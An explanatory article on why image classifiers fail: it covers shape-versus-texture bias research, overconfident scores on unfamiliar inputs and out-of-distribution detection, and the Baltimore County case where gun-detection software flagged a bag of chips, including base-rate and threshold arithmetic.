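The finer shuffle also destroys many of the patches that a BagNet would use. Its tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches lie entirely within one tile. A network that classified only by such patches would probably do badly on these pictures too. ResNet-50's low score shows that it needs intact local detail, but not whether that detail is best called shape or texture.

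The two designs answer different questions:

| | Conflicting cues | One cue reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Shape of one object, texture of another | One object with less shape, texture or colour |
| Measure | Share of shape answers among shape and texture answers | Share of original accuracy that remains |
| Basic result for ResNet-50 | 22% shape | 80% after smoothing, 28% after the finer shuffle |
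| Conclusion it supports | Texture usually prevails when style transfer sets it against shape | The network can often manage with less texture, but not with broken local detail |
| Conclusion it doesn't support | The network needs texture to recognise ordinary photographs | Shape would prevail if the cues disagreed |

Both results can be true of one network, which can recognize a cat without its texture and still classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Suppose a cat's shape adds 3 to the raw score for "cat", its fur adds 4, and no other label scores above 2. Without the fur, "cat" still wins with a score of 3. If elephant skin replaces the fur and raises the score for "elephant" to 4, "elephant" wins by 4 to 3.

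A small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that a viewer ignores a cue, either. People kept 76% of their accuracy after the finer shuffle, far more than the basic ResNet-50, even though they overwhelmingly chose shape in the conflict test. They could presumably still recognise objects from the remaining cues.

The studies disagree about what to call the cue, but their common finding matters more for explaining strange confusions. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when a picture's nine large tiles were in the wrong places. Like the BagNet results, this suggests that older networks relied fairly little on the overall arrangement, which lets people see at once that a scene is a fight between birds.

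Reliance on texture also varies with the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on satellite and medical images. Smoothing away texture reduced performance more for the satellite networks than for those trained on everyday photographs, and removing colour was especially harmful on most of the medical datasets. Fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline, so texture can be a good cue in satellite images.

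### Doubts about the measure

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many conflict pictures don't contain two recognisable cues. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or texture in such pictures and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture. People's 95.9% shape bias may therefore come partly from textures they couldn't identify.

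Kim and colleagues point out a weakness in the formula for shape bias. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias, 80%, as one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. A network can also raise its score just by getting worse at identifying textures.

Their replacement uses separate pictures for each cue and measures how well a network recognises each. A picture scores 1 if the network ranks the correct label first among all its labels, and 1/3 if it ranks it third. On these pictures, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the conflict pictures. The lower figure supports Burgert and colleagues' doubts about a strong texture bias. But it depends on which objects the researchers chose as having a distinctive shape or texture, and it doesn't show which cue the network would follow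 if the two conflicted.

Kim and colleagues don't fully accept the suppression design either, because they think it doesn't fully account for low-level texture cues. The claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture looks too strong, but researchers haven't agreed on a measure to replace the conflict test.

### Larger models and models that answer in text

On the original conflict test, some large models come much closer to people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a transformer with 22 billion weights, trained on about 4 billion pictures and then further on ImageNet. The model differs from the older convolutional networks in size, training data and design, so the result can't show which of these raised the figure. Design alone seems unlikely to explain it. Hermann and colleagues had replaced the convolutions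 in a ResNet-50 with a form of attention, the operation that transformers use, and the network's shape bias stayed near 20%.

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed such models the conflict pictures and asked them to choose the best description from a list. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50's but below people's.

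Much of this advantage appears to come from the image network inside the model. CLIP, which many of the models use as their image network, already had a shape bias of about 60%. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 vision-language models with their image networks and found a significant difference in only four. Shape bias was higher in two of these models and lower in the other two.

The researchers could also raise shape bias to 72% or lower it to 49% by changing how the question asked for shape or texture, with little effect on accuracy. The image network had evidently passed on information about both cues. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates for current systems.

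Work from 2026 still finds that training affects whether networks prefer texture or shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks mostly classified a new set of small conflict pictures by texture, while networks trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar shift with an edge-based training method. Its network also lost more accuracy than the original when the researchers shuffled image tiles, as expected if it depended more on shape. Even so, the paper describes the result as a change in preference, not as proof that the network relies less on texture.

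### Does more shape bias make a network more robust?

Geirhos and colleagues argued that relying on shape helps a network recognize damaged images, since noise or snow can spoil a texture while leaving the outline visible. Their results were mixed. They tested ResNet-50 on images damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur and fog, using an error score in which lower is better.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet | Average error score on damaged pictures |
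|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network trained only on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81% but did slightly worse on average than the ordinary one. It coped better with noise but worse with most kinds of blur. Training on both stylised and ordinary pictures gave a clear improvement, possibly because the pictures were more varied.

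*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) separated these explanations by training networks on edge maps, which show outlines with almost no texture. This increased shape bias but did not consistently improve robustness. Training on stylised pictures increased both, so the paper suggests that these pictures improve robustness by acting as data augmentation, and that the higher shape bias is largely a by-product.

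Comparisons between existing networks don't establish a benefit either. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell steadily as shape bias rose. Networks that used shape and texture about equally did best against small disturbances designed to fool them. Kim and colleagues, using their separate measures, found that the more accurate ResNet-50 networks were better at recognising both cues.

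A higher shape bias can still accompany better accuracy on pictures with little useful texture. Hermann and colleagues' changes to training raised accuracy on sketches from 22.4% to 30.5%, even as accuracy on photographs fell. The transformer with 22 billion weights also did very well on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, but its size and training data alone could explain that.

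## Cats diagnosed with COVID-19: confident answers on unfamiliar images

In a June 2020 paper, researchers showed photographs of cats to a classifier trained to detect COVID-19 in medical scans. According to Skepchick's *Artificial Intelligence, Racism, Cats, and COVID-19*, the classifier gave the disease a score of 100%, while a second model that the researchers had designed to express uncertainty gave it 51%, close to an even split between the two possible labels.

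These two figures come from a secondhand account. Improbable Research's *Dead Salmon Spirit* (2020) reproduces a note in which one of the authors said the paper "has been retracted", without giving a reason. Skepchick describes the classifier as a model for CT scans, but the paper's abstract refers to chest X-rays.

A month later, the same five researchers published a similar study, *Probabilistic Neighbourhood Component Analysis* (Mallick, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2020), with shoulder and hand X-rays in place of cats. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on 275 chest X-rays with COVID-19 and 76 without. They compared five ways of doing this, including an ordinary last layer, an ensemble (several networks whose scores are averaged) and a Bayesian network, which uses a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. Both the ordinary and the Bayesian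 version confidently labelled a shoulder as COVID-19. The researchers' own method, which compares embeddings, gave far fewer confident answers on shoulders and hands.

All five models were right about 77–82% of the time on chest X-rays from the original collection, but only 37–44% on X-rays from another source. A program that always answered "COVID-19" would have scored 78% on the first collection and 31% on the second. The models may have leaned heavily towards COVID-19, the more common label in the original collection, which could partly explain the shoulder's diagnosis. The more cautious method scored 37% on the second collection, no better than the others.

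A reader of the Skepchick article objected that the cat test was unfair because nobody would use the software on cats. That is a reasonable point about cats, but a hospital could easily send a shoulder X-ray to the wrong program.

### Why a high score does not mean a familiar image

A softmax score depends only on the differences between the labels' raw scores, so it compares the listed labels with each other and doesn't test whether any of them fits the image. A network trained on chest images measures the same features in a photo of a cat. If pale fur happens to produce values that the last layer associates with disease, the score for disease will be high, even though the picture contains no lungs.

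A low score doesn't show that an image is unfamiliar either. A blurred X-ray of an ordinary chest might score 0.51 because the image is ambiguous, and more training data would not make it clearer. Uncertainty about a cat, by contrast, comes from the model, which has learned nothing about cats.

To show how similar risk scores can differ in reliability, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (*Second opinion needed*, 2021) trained a simple heart-disease model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same patient data. The average predicted risks for two patients were fairly similar, at 55% and 65%. But the standard deviation of the predictions was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second, so a doctor would have more reason to investigate the second patient further.

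Ensembles apply this idea to neural networks, and so does dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and compares the answers. The evidence is mixed on how well these methods express uncertainty about out-of-distribution inputs. Kompa and colleagues consider both good at it, but Mallick and colleagues found that ensembles and Bayesian networks became more overconfident as the amount of training data shrank. Several networks trained on the same few lung images can all make the same mistake about a picture of a cat. In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues found that Bayesian networks and dropout failed to flag unfamiliar inputs even in a two-dimensional toy problem.

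Developers can let a classifier abstain and leave the decision to a person. In one scheme that Kompa and colleagues describe, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and abstaining carries a fixed penalty, say 0.2. The classifier should then answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 80%. If it uses the softmax score as that chance, it will abstain on the blurred X-ray, which scores 0.51, and answer on the cat, which scores 0.99.

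### Scores that rise away from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, scores become more extreme as inputs become stranger.

A ReLU is a unit that passes on its input if the input is positive (the unit is "on") and outputs zero otherwise (it is "off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network computes each raw score with a single linear formula. Inputs that switch on the same units share these formulas, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line that leaves it never returns.

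Now take almost any picture and multiply its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. The picture moves along a straight line through the regions. Because there are finitely many regions and the line can't return to any of them, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, every raw score changes at a constant rate. Suppose the raw score for "car crash" is $1 + 0.5\alpha$ and the score for "sport", the only other label, is $2 + 0.3\alpha$. The difference is $0.2\alpha - 1$:

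| $\alpha$ | Difference in raw scores | Softmax score for "car crash" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.9999 |

The score approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The argument fails only if two labels have identical rates in the final region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide all raw scores by a constant before applying the softmax function, but the score still approaches 1, only more slowly.

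The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and $\alpha$ cannot grow indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested images of random noise, multiplying each by the smallest factor that gave some label a score of 99.9%, then moving the pixel values back into the permitted range. In each of the four ordinary networks they tested, at least 98.7% of these images still gave some label a score above 95%.

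The theorem can't be used to predict the score a cat photograph will get, because the photograph isn't an X-ray with its pixel values multiplied. But the theorem does show that a standard network doesn't automatically become less confident when an input is sufficiently unlike its training data.

### Tests on natural photographs

Two collections of ordinary photographs test classifiers more realistically than noise images, which are artificial, or cat pictures, which a lung classifier is unlikely to receive. One shows familiar kinds of objects in unfamiliar positions, and the other contains pictures chosen because a network had failed on them.

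For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. An app randomly assigned the room, one of three camera angles and the object's orientation, so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. The app showed the orientation with a rotating box instead of a sample photograph, to avoid steering people towards a particular kind of chair. Nearly 6,000 people took 95,824 pictures, and the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object.

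ImageNet includes 113 of these kinds of object. Six well-known networks from 2012 to 2018 were 40–45 percentage points less accurate on these objects than on ImageNet's own test pictures. The objects were mostly centred and unobstructed, so clutter can't explain the drop. However, some of the odd angles are hard for people too, and the overall figure combines the effects of room, angle and rotation.

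Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, instead searched for pictures that classifiers get wrong. For ImageNet-A, they chose 200 ImageNet labels that are hard to confuse innocently. Mixing up two breeds of terrier would not count for much, but mistaking a Persian cat for a candle would. They filtered the pictures as follows:

1. They downloaded pictures of each kind of object from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr.
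2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of every picture and discarded the picture if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct label a score above 0.15.
3. They allowed each particular confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, at most 15 times.
4. They looked through the remainder and kept clear pictures that showed only one of the listed objects.

For dragonflies, filtering reduced 81,413 pictures to 8,925, then to 1,452 and finally to 80. The complete set has 7,500 pictures. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select them, labelled about 2% correctly, compared with roughly 90% for people, so the networks evidently share weaknesses. The 2% is not an estimate of accuracy on everyday photographs, because only 11% of the dragonfly pictures passed the first filter.

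Some of the errors are ones no person would make. As an alligator swam through a series of frames, a classifier's label jumped between unrelated things, and it labeled other pictures of the animal "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Hendrycks and colleagues also found errors linked to background cues of the kind Waterbirds was built to study. Snow led to the label "shovel", and feeders led to "hummingbird".

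ImageNet-O tests whether a classifier gives low scores to objects that are not on its list. The researchers took the full ImageNet collection, removed pictures in the 1,000 standard categories, and kept those to which a ResNet-50 still gave a high score. They checked these by hand and ended up with 2,000 pictures. One shows a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which is not on the standard list, although triceratops is. The researchers then tried to separate these pictures from ordinary ones using DenseNet-121's highest softmax score, and the result was close to chance.

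Later models named the objects much more accurately. In 2021, Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP labelled 77% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 3% for a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, and 72% of ObjectNet, compared with 33%. Part of the gap on ImageNet-A arises because its pictures were selected for being misclassified by a model very similar to the ResNet-101. Higher accuracy on listed objects also doesn't show that a model gives low scores to unlisted ones, which ImageNet-O measures.

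### Three ways to score familiarity

Out-of-distribution detection adds a second output to a classifier, a score for how unfamiliar the input is. If the score is above a threshold, the system can withhold the label or ask a person to decide. Three kinds of score are common.

The simplest way to detect unfamiliar images is to take the model's highest softmax score for each image and treat a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. This method needs no extra training and works better than the cat example suggests, because many unfamiliar inputs do get somewhat lower scores. Hendrycks and colleagues described it as still competitive, although it was several years old and they had built ImageNet-O specifically to defeat it.

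The energy score uses the same raw scores but keeps information about their size:

$$E = -\log\left(e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_q}\right)$$

High energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 have an energy of −4.17, while −4, −6 and −7, which give the same softmax scores, have an energy of 3.83. But an unfamiliar input that produces large raw scores has low energy, so this test misses it.

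The third option is to ignore the label scores and measure how far the input's embedding is from those of the training examples, or from their average. Kompa and colleagues point out that many methods for estimating uncertainty are based on distance from earlier observations.

An invented classifier with a two-number embedding illustrates the difference. Its last layer uses the first number as the raw score for "car crash", the second as the raw score for "street fight", and always 0 as the raw score for "sport". Its training crashes have an average embedding of (5, 1), and 95% of them lie within 2 units of that average. An ordinary crash at (5, 2) has a highest softmax score of $e^5/(e^5+e^2+e^0)$, or 0.95. A cartoon at (9, −6) is $\sqrt{(9-5)^2+(-6-1)^2}$, or 8.1 units, from the average crash.

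| Clip | Embedding | Highest softmax score | Energy | Distance from the average crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crash | (5, 2) | 0.95 | −5.1 | 1.0 |
| Cockfight | (6, 2) | 0.98 | −6.0 | 1.4 |
| Cartoon | (9, −6) | 0.9999 | −9.0 | 8.1 |

The cartoon looks like the most familiar of the three clips by the first two scores. The distance score flags it as unfamiliar because it is well beyond the limit of 2 units, but misses the cockfight, which is within that limit.

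Distance also stops being useful if the calculation makes it relative. One method that Mallick and colleagues tested gives each training image's label a weight of $e^{-\text{distance}^2}$, then divides by the total weight. Suppose there are only two training images, one with COVID-19 and one without, at distances of 1 and 2 respectively from a new X-ray. COVID-19 gets 95% of the total weight. If a cat lies at distances of 10 and 11, both weights are tiny, but the nearer image's label still gets almost 100%. Dividing by the total removes the information that the cat is far from both images, as the softmax function also does.

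Mallick and colleagues' own method averages these weights over many versions of the network before dividing. An unfamiliar picture may land near different training images in different versions, which would spread the votes more evenly. This probably explains why the method gave fewer confident answers on pictures of shoulders and hands.

Other models use an input's absolute distance from the training examples. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, Gaussian processes, a statistical method that compares each new input with all the training examples, always gave high uncertainty for out-of-distribution data. But they become impractical for large datasets, and they need a suitable measure of similarity, which is hard to choose for photographs.

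### Near and far cases

Hein and colleagues tried to correct the overconfidence by adding noise images to the training set and training the network to give every label the same score on them. For each noise image, they also searched for a slight variation with a high score and trained on that version. This training hardly changed the error rate on ordinary test images. The table shows how well the highest softmax score separated familiar from unfamiliar images, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

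| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Grey photographs | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.883 | 0.912 |
| Photographs of 10 kinds of object | House numbers | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| Photographs of 10 kinds of object | Photographs of 100 other kinds | 0.856 | 0.852 |

For the network trained on digits, letters were harder to detect as unfamiliar than photographs were. With ordinary training, a threshold that accepted 95% of the digits also accepted 37% of the letters, but only 0.3% of the photographs. For the network trained on photographs, house numbers were at first no easier to detect than other photographs. Training with noise nearly solved the problem for house numbers and made no difference for the other photographs.

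Inputs far from the training data differ from it in many ways, such as colour, sharpness and layout, and a detector can use any of these differences. A letter differs from a digit only in the shape of its strokes. Training on digits rewards only features that separate one digit from another, so the network may not learn to represent the tail that turns an O into a Q. Some letters can't be detected at all, since a handwritten O may be identical to a zero.

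Researchers call unfamiliar inputs near or far out-of-distribution, depending on how closely they resemble the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise earlier tests for using far inputs such as textures and synthetic blobs, some of which a detector could identify from local image statistics alone. They took the ImageNet-O photographs from the same larger collection as the training pictures, so that the two sets would differ mainly in what they show. OpenOOD, a benchmark that compares many detection methods under the same conditions, reports results for near and far inputs separately. A single average could make a detector look reliable when it had mostly succeeded on the easy cases.

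### Two scenes of violence

Cockfight videos are close to the training data of a classifier trained on violent video. They may share many cues with car crash videos, and they come from the same phones and the same social network. If the classifier has learned only the shared cues, the birds may hardly affect the embedding. The distance score will then be as low as in the invented example. A better threshold can't help, because any threshold low enough to catch the cockfight would also reject many real crashes.

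An operator who tests a detector on cartoons and holiday videos will therefore greatly overestimate how well it works. A useful test set would contain scenes that resemble crashes but are not on the label list, such as animal fights, rodeos and demolition work. Useful training examples for a "none of these" label would include such scenes too, since Hein and colleagues' results suggest that training on noise helps little with images that resemble the labelled classes. Adding labelled cockfights would help with cockfights and perhaps with dogfights, but it is hard to predict how much it would help with robot combat.

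Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would give the wrong result for some videos. A real crash filmed from a drone could be unlike every training clip, so the detector would withhold a label that might well have been correct. One of the untested explanations is that Facebook's training data contained cockfights mislabelled as crashes. If so, cockfights were familiar inputs, and a detector would not have flagged them.

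## A bag of chips reported as a gun: alarms for rare objects

Software that searches school camera footage for guns must classify a vast number of phones, bottles and bags for every gun it might find. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells one such system to more than 600 schools, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. Baltimore County, Maryland, bought it in 2023. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School when the system mistook it for a gun. Police officers, many with guns drawn, handcuffed him and three friends.

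### From alert to armed response

The district's rules require people to check every alert before anyone calls the police. Omnilert's reviewers look at the image first. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, which should end the matter. Principals and other staff receive the same messages, but only for their information.

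The district published most of the times below. The approval by Omnilert's reviewers and the dispatch time come from the students' later legal complaint, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 pm | The software flags Allen, and Omnilert's reviewers approve the image |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out |
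| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Dispatchers send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

According to the complaint, the three officials recognised a bag of chips, and the system automatically sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert. The alert had gone to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education later investigated how the principal missed the notice. The Baltimore Banner reports that she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The investigators noted that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the notice.

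UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, relaying an Ars Technica article, adds that she messaged the school's officer that the object "might not" be a weapon, and that she had no training on the system. Investigators heard that principals had been trained in person, but couldn't confirm it because nobody supplied attendance logs.

The officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The report mentioned neither the cancellation nor the principal's doubt. The students allege in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the officers also had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

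The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026, alleging negligence and an unlawful stop and search. They want damages and a ban on the system until the district has adequate procedures, according to *Omnilert*, a page by some of their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. No court has ruled on the allegations. A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the inspector general found that she hadn't seen it.

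The software made only the first error, and Omnilert's reviewers made the second by approving the image. The district's reviewers then corrected both errors. The armed response followed because people later passed on the cancelled alert without checking whether it was still active.

### What "99% false" means

According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the lawsuit cites the inspector general's report as finding that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives that did not require a police response. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* shortens this to 99% false positives. The Baltimore Banner, which covered the report when it came out in November 2025, makes the narrower claim that fewer than 1% of the alerts required staff to notify the police. It puts the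 total number of alerts since 2023 at "thousands", without an exact count.

An alert that doesn't require the police is not always a mistake by the classifier. In a radio interview summarised in Omnilert's *Experts Share the Value of AI Security Technology*, the inspector general, Richard Henry, said that reviewers had dismissed about 96% of alerts immediately. The dismissed alerts included police officers, cadets, stage props and students playing Senior Assassin, a game with toy guns. If the software flags a police officer's pistol, it has recognised a gun correctly. Suppose that, of 1,000 alerts, 300 show officers' pistols and 5 show a student's gun. Then 30.5% of the alerts are right about the object, but only 0.5% are right about a threat. (The counts are invented.)

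Alerts that did bring the police weren't necessarily correct either. Less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, an AI alert at Parkville High School, in the same county, brought police, who found no threat, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The published percentages therefore don't measure how often the software misread an object, though they do show that almost none of its alerts warranted a police response.

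### Why a rare object makes most alarms false

This would happen even with a very good detector. In an invented district, cameras record a million sightings a day, where a sighting is one object carried past one camera. The detector raises a false alarm on one harmless sighting in 100,000, which makes 10 false alarms a day, or 18,250 in five years. If one student carries a real gun past a camera in that time and the detector finds it, one alarm in 18,251 is right. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is about 0.005%, although the detector judges 99.999% of all sightings correctly.

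The general formula uses the base rate $\pi$, which is the share of sightings that really show a gun, together with the recall $r$ and the false positive rate $f$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In the example, $\pi$ is about 1 in 1.8 billion and the false positive rate $f$ is 1 in 100,000, so false alarms outnumber real ones by about 18,000 to one. Cutting $f$ to a tenth would leave one false alarm a day, and only one alarm in 1,826 would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, $f$ would have to fall to about 1 in 1.8 billion.

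A false positive rate also means little until the seller explains what it counts. Baltimore County has about 9,500 cameras. If software checked one frame per second from each, it would check about 821 million frames a day. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 frames, it would raise about 8,200 false alarms a day instead of 10.

The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county sees 12 false positives a day. Neither the district nor Omnilert has confirmed the figure, but it is consistent with a total in the thousands. Across 9,500 cameras, that rate would be about one false alarm per camera every two years. Someone testing the software on a few cameras for a month might well see none.

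The base rate also affects how to read the score on a single alert. The Kenwood alert had a confidence rating of 90%, according to the complaint. Suppose a detector learned from equal numbers of guns and harmless objects. If its scores are accurate for that mix, a gun is nine times as likely as a harmless object to produce an image that scores 0.9. In a school where one carried object in a million is a gun, the odds that the same image shows a gun are about nine in a million. A principal who reads "90%" on her phone can't easily make that correction.

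### Where to set the threshold

As with the car crashes, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed guns. With invented figures:

| Threshold | Visible guns found | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 100 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 30 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 30% | 1 |

Choosing a row means comparing the harm of the two errors. Let $p$ be the actual probability that an image shows a gun, $m$ the harm of missing one and $c$ the harm of a needless alarm. Staying silent costs $pm$ on average, while an alarm costs $(1-p)c$. An alarm is therefore worthwhile when

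$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

If missing a gun is a million times as bad as wasting a minute of a reviewer's time, the system should ask for a review whenever the probability of a gun exceeds about one in a million. Sending armed officers to a harmless teenager does far more harm than wasting a minute. If sending them is a hundredth as bad as missing a gun, police should go only when the probability is above about 1%.

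This is essentially Omnilert's defence. The company told WMAR-2 News that it builds its system to refer anything that could be a firearm to trained people, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the district's superintendent made a similar argument, and Omnilert maintained that the system had "operated as designed". The arithmetic supports a low threshold for review, as long as a false alert leads only to a review.

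### A few pixels in a hand

A better detector would offer better choices than the rows in that table, but the image limits how good it can be. Suppose a camera's pictures are 1,920 pixels wide and cover 20 metres at the distance where a student is standing. A pistol 18 centimetres long then takes up about 17 pixels, and the hand may hide half of them. If the software shrinks the picture to a third of its width before analysing it, the visible part of the gun is about 3 pixels long. Analysing the picture in pieces at full resolution avoids that loss but can't add detail the camera never recorded.

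Movement removes more detail. A hand that swings at 2 metres per second travels 8 centimetres during a 1/25-second exposure, which smears the object over about 8 pixels of the full-size picture, nearly the length of the visible part of the gun. At that size, a phone, a folded bag and a pistol can all produce much the same dark or shiny patch. If guns and harmless objects produce it equally often, the patch provides no evidence either way, and no threshold can separate them. The New Republic quotes Omnilert's claim that its system distinguishes guns from objects such as phones and hand tools. The system may do so in clear images and still fail on a patch like this.

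A detector may also use the position of the hand as a cue, since pictures of armed people usually show a hand gripping the gun. But people hold phones and snacks in similar ways.

Something like this may have happened at Kenwood. The inspector general's report, as quoted by The Baltimore Banner, attributes the perceived threat to "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", and press accounts reported that Allen's hand, not the bag, had set off the alert. But the investigators also described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at an angle, near his hip or pocket. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* attributes the alert to the position of his hand while holding an item. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed problems with the image, including how the bag was lit.

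The hand and the bag probably both contributed to the false alarm. Anyone with the footage and access to the software could test this by blanking out only the bag, then restoring it and replacing the hand with an open palm. If the gun score fell sharply in both cases, the detection depended on the combination.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software doesn't use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object, according to The Baltimore Banner. Allen's grandfather disagrees. A detector can make more errors on one group even if race isn't an input, for example if dark objects are harder to distinguish from dark skin in poor light. To rule that out, investigators would have to compare false alarm rates between groups of students on comparable footage.

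### The gun at Antioch High School

Omnilert's system was also running at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, on 22 January 2025, but it raised no alert when a 17-year-old fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself.

Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* reports that the district's spokesman attributed the failure to the position of the cameras. Omnilert told CBS News that the gun "was not visible to the camera". It told Undark, more specifically, that the shooter had not brandished the weapon in view of cameras "running visual gun detection", and that it now recommends switching on detection for all eligible cameras where feasible. The statement to Undark leaves open whether a camera without the software could have recorded the gun. Landymore's *Company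 Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a survivor has sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system.

If Omnilert's account is right, the classifier made no error at Antioch, because it never received a picture of the gun. Lowering the threshold would have produced more false alarms and still missed the gun. Recall measured on pictures of guns therefore overstates how many armed students a system will catch. If a detector finds 90% of the guns that appear on camera, but only 30% of armed students show a gun to a camera before they fire, the system gives a warning in 27% of cases, perhaps only seconds before the first shot.

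Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well scientifically, but that researchers don't yet know how successful they are in the real world. School shootings are so rare that even a large district may go years without one, which makes high precision hard to achieve and recall hard to measure. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, reports having identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but that count leaves out the guns it missed and the harmless objects it flagged.

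Critics of the Nashville district argued that metal detectors would probably have found the weapon. Metal detectors can find a hidden gun, but they also depend on people. Education Week (2026) reports that a Dallas student walked through a school's metal detectors in April 2024 and shot a classmate later that day, and that the district's police blamed "human error".

### How much human review can correct

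Omnilert's defence of frequent false alerts depends on reviewers catching them. Staff dismissed nearly all of the Baltimore County alerts, and district officials dismissed the one at Kenwood within two minutes. But Omnilert's reviewers had approved the Kenwood alert seconds after the software raised it, and a company spokesperson told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun.

The two groups may have reached different verdicts because they looked at different material. According to the complaint, Omnilert's staff reviewed an image, while UA.News reports that the district's employees reviewed camera footage. A few more seconds of video could show the bag from another side or Allen eating from it. But the principal watched the video too and still reported the alert.

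Human review also failed in Florida, where ZeroEyes' software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun and the company's reviewers let the alert through. ZeroEyes told Undark that the screens in its operations centre stay blank until the software identifies a gun. The reviewers therefore see only images that the software has already classified as guns, often without having watched what led up to them. Undark describes a process said to take less than five seconds from capturing the image to alerting the police. That is fast enough to help in a shooting, but it leaves reviewers little time to notice a mistake.

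Even if reviewers wrongly approved only 1% of the invented district's 18,250 false alarms, they would send the police to a harmless scene about 183 times in five years, or three times a month. A second group of reviewers with the same error rate would cut this to about two in five years if its mistakes were independent of the first group's. They are unlikely to be, because a blurred patch that misleads one person may mislead the next. Reviewers also have to stay alert through thousands of harmless images so that they don't dismiss the real gun. Facebook had a similar fear that its moderators would miss an attack among flagged game streams.

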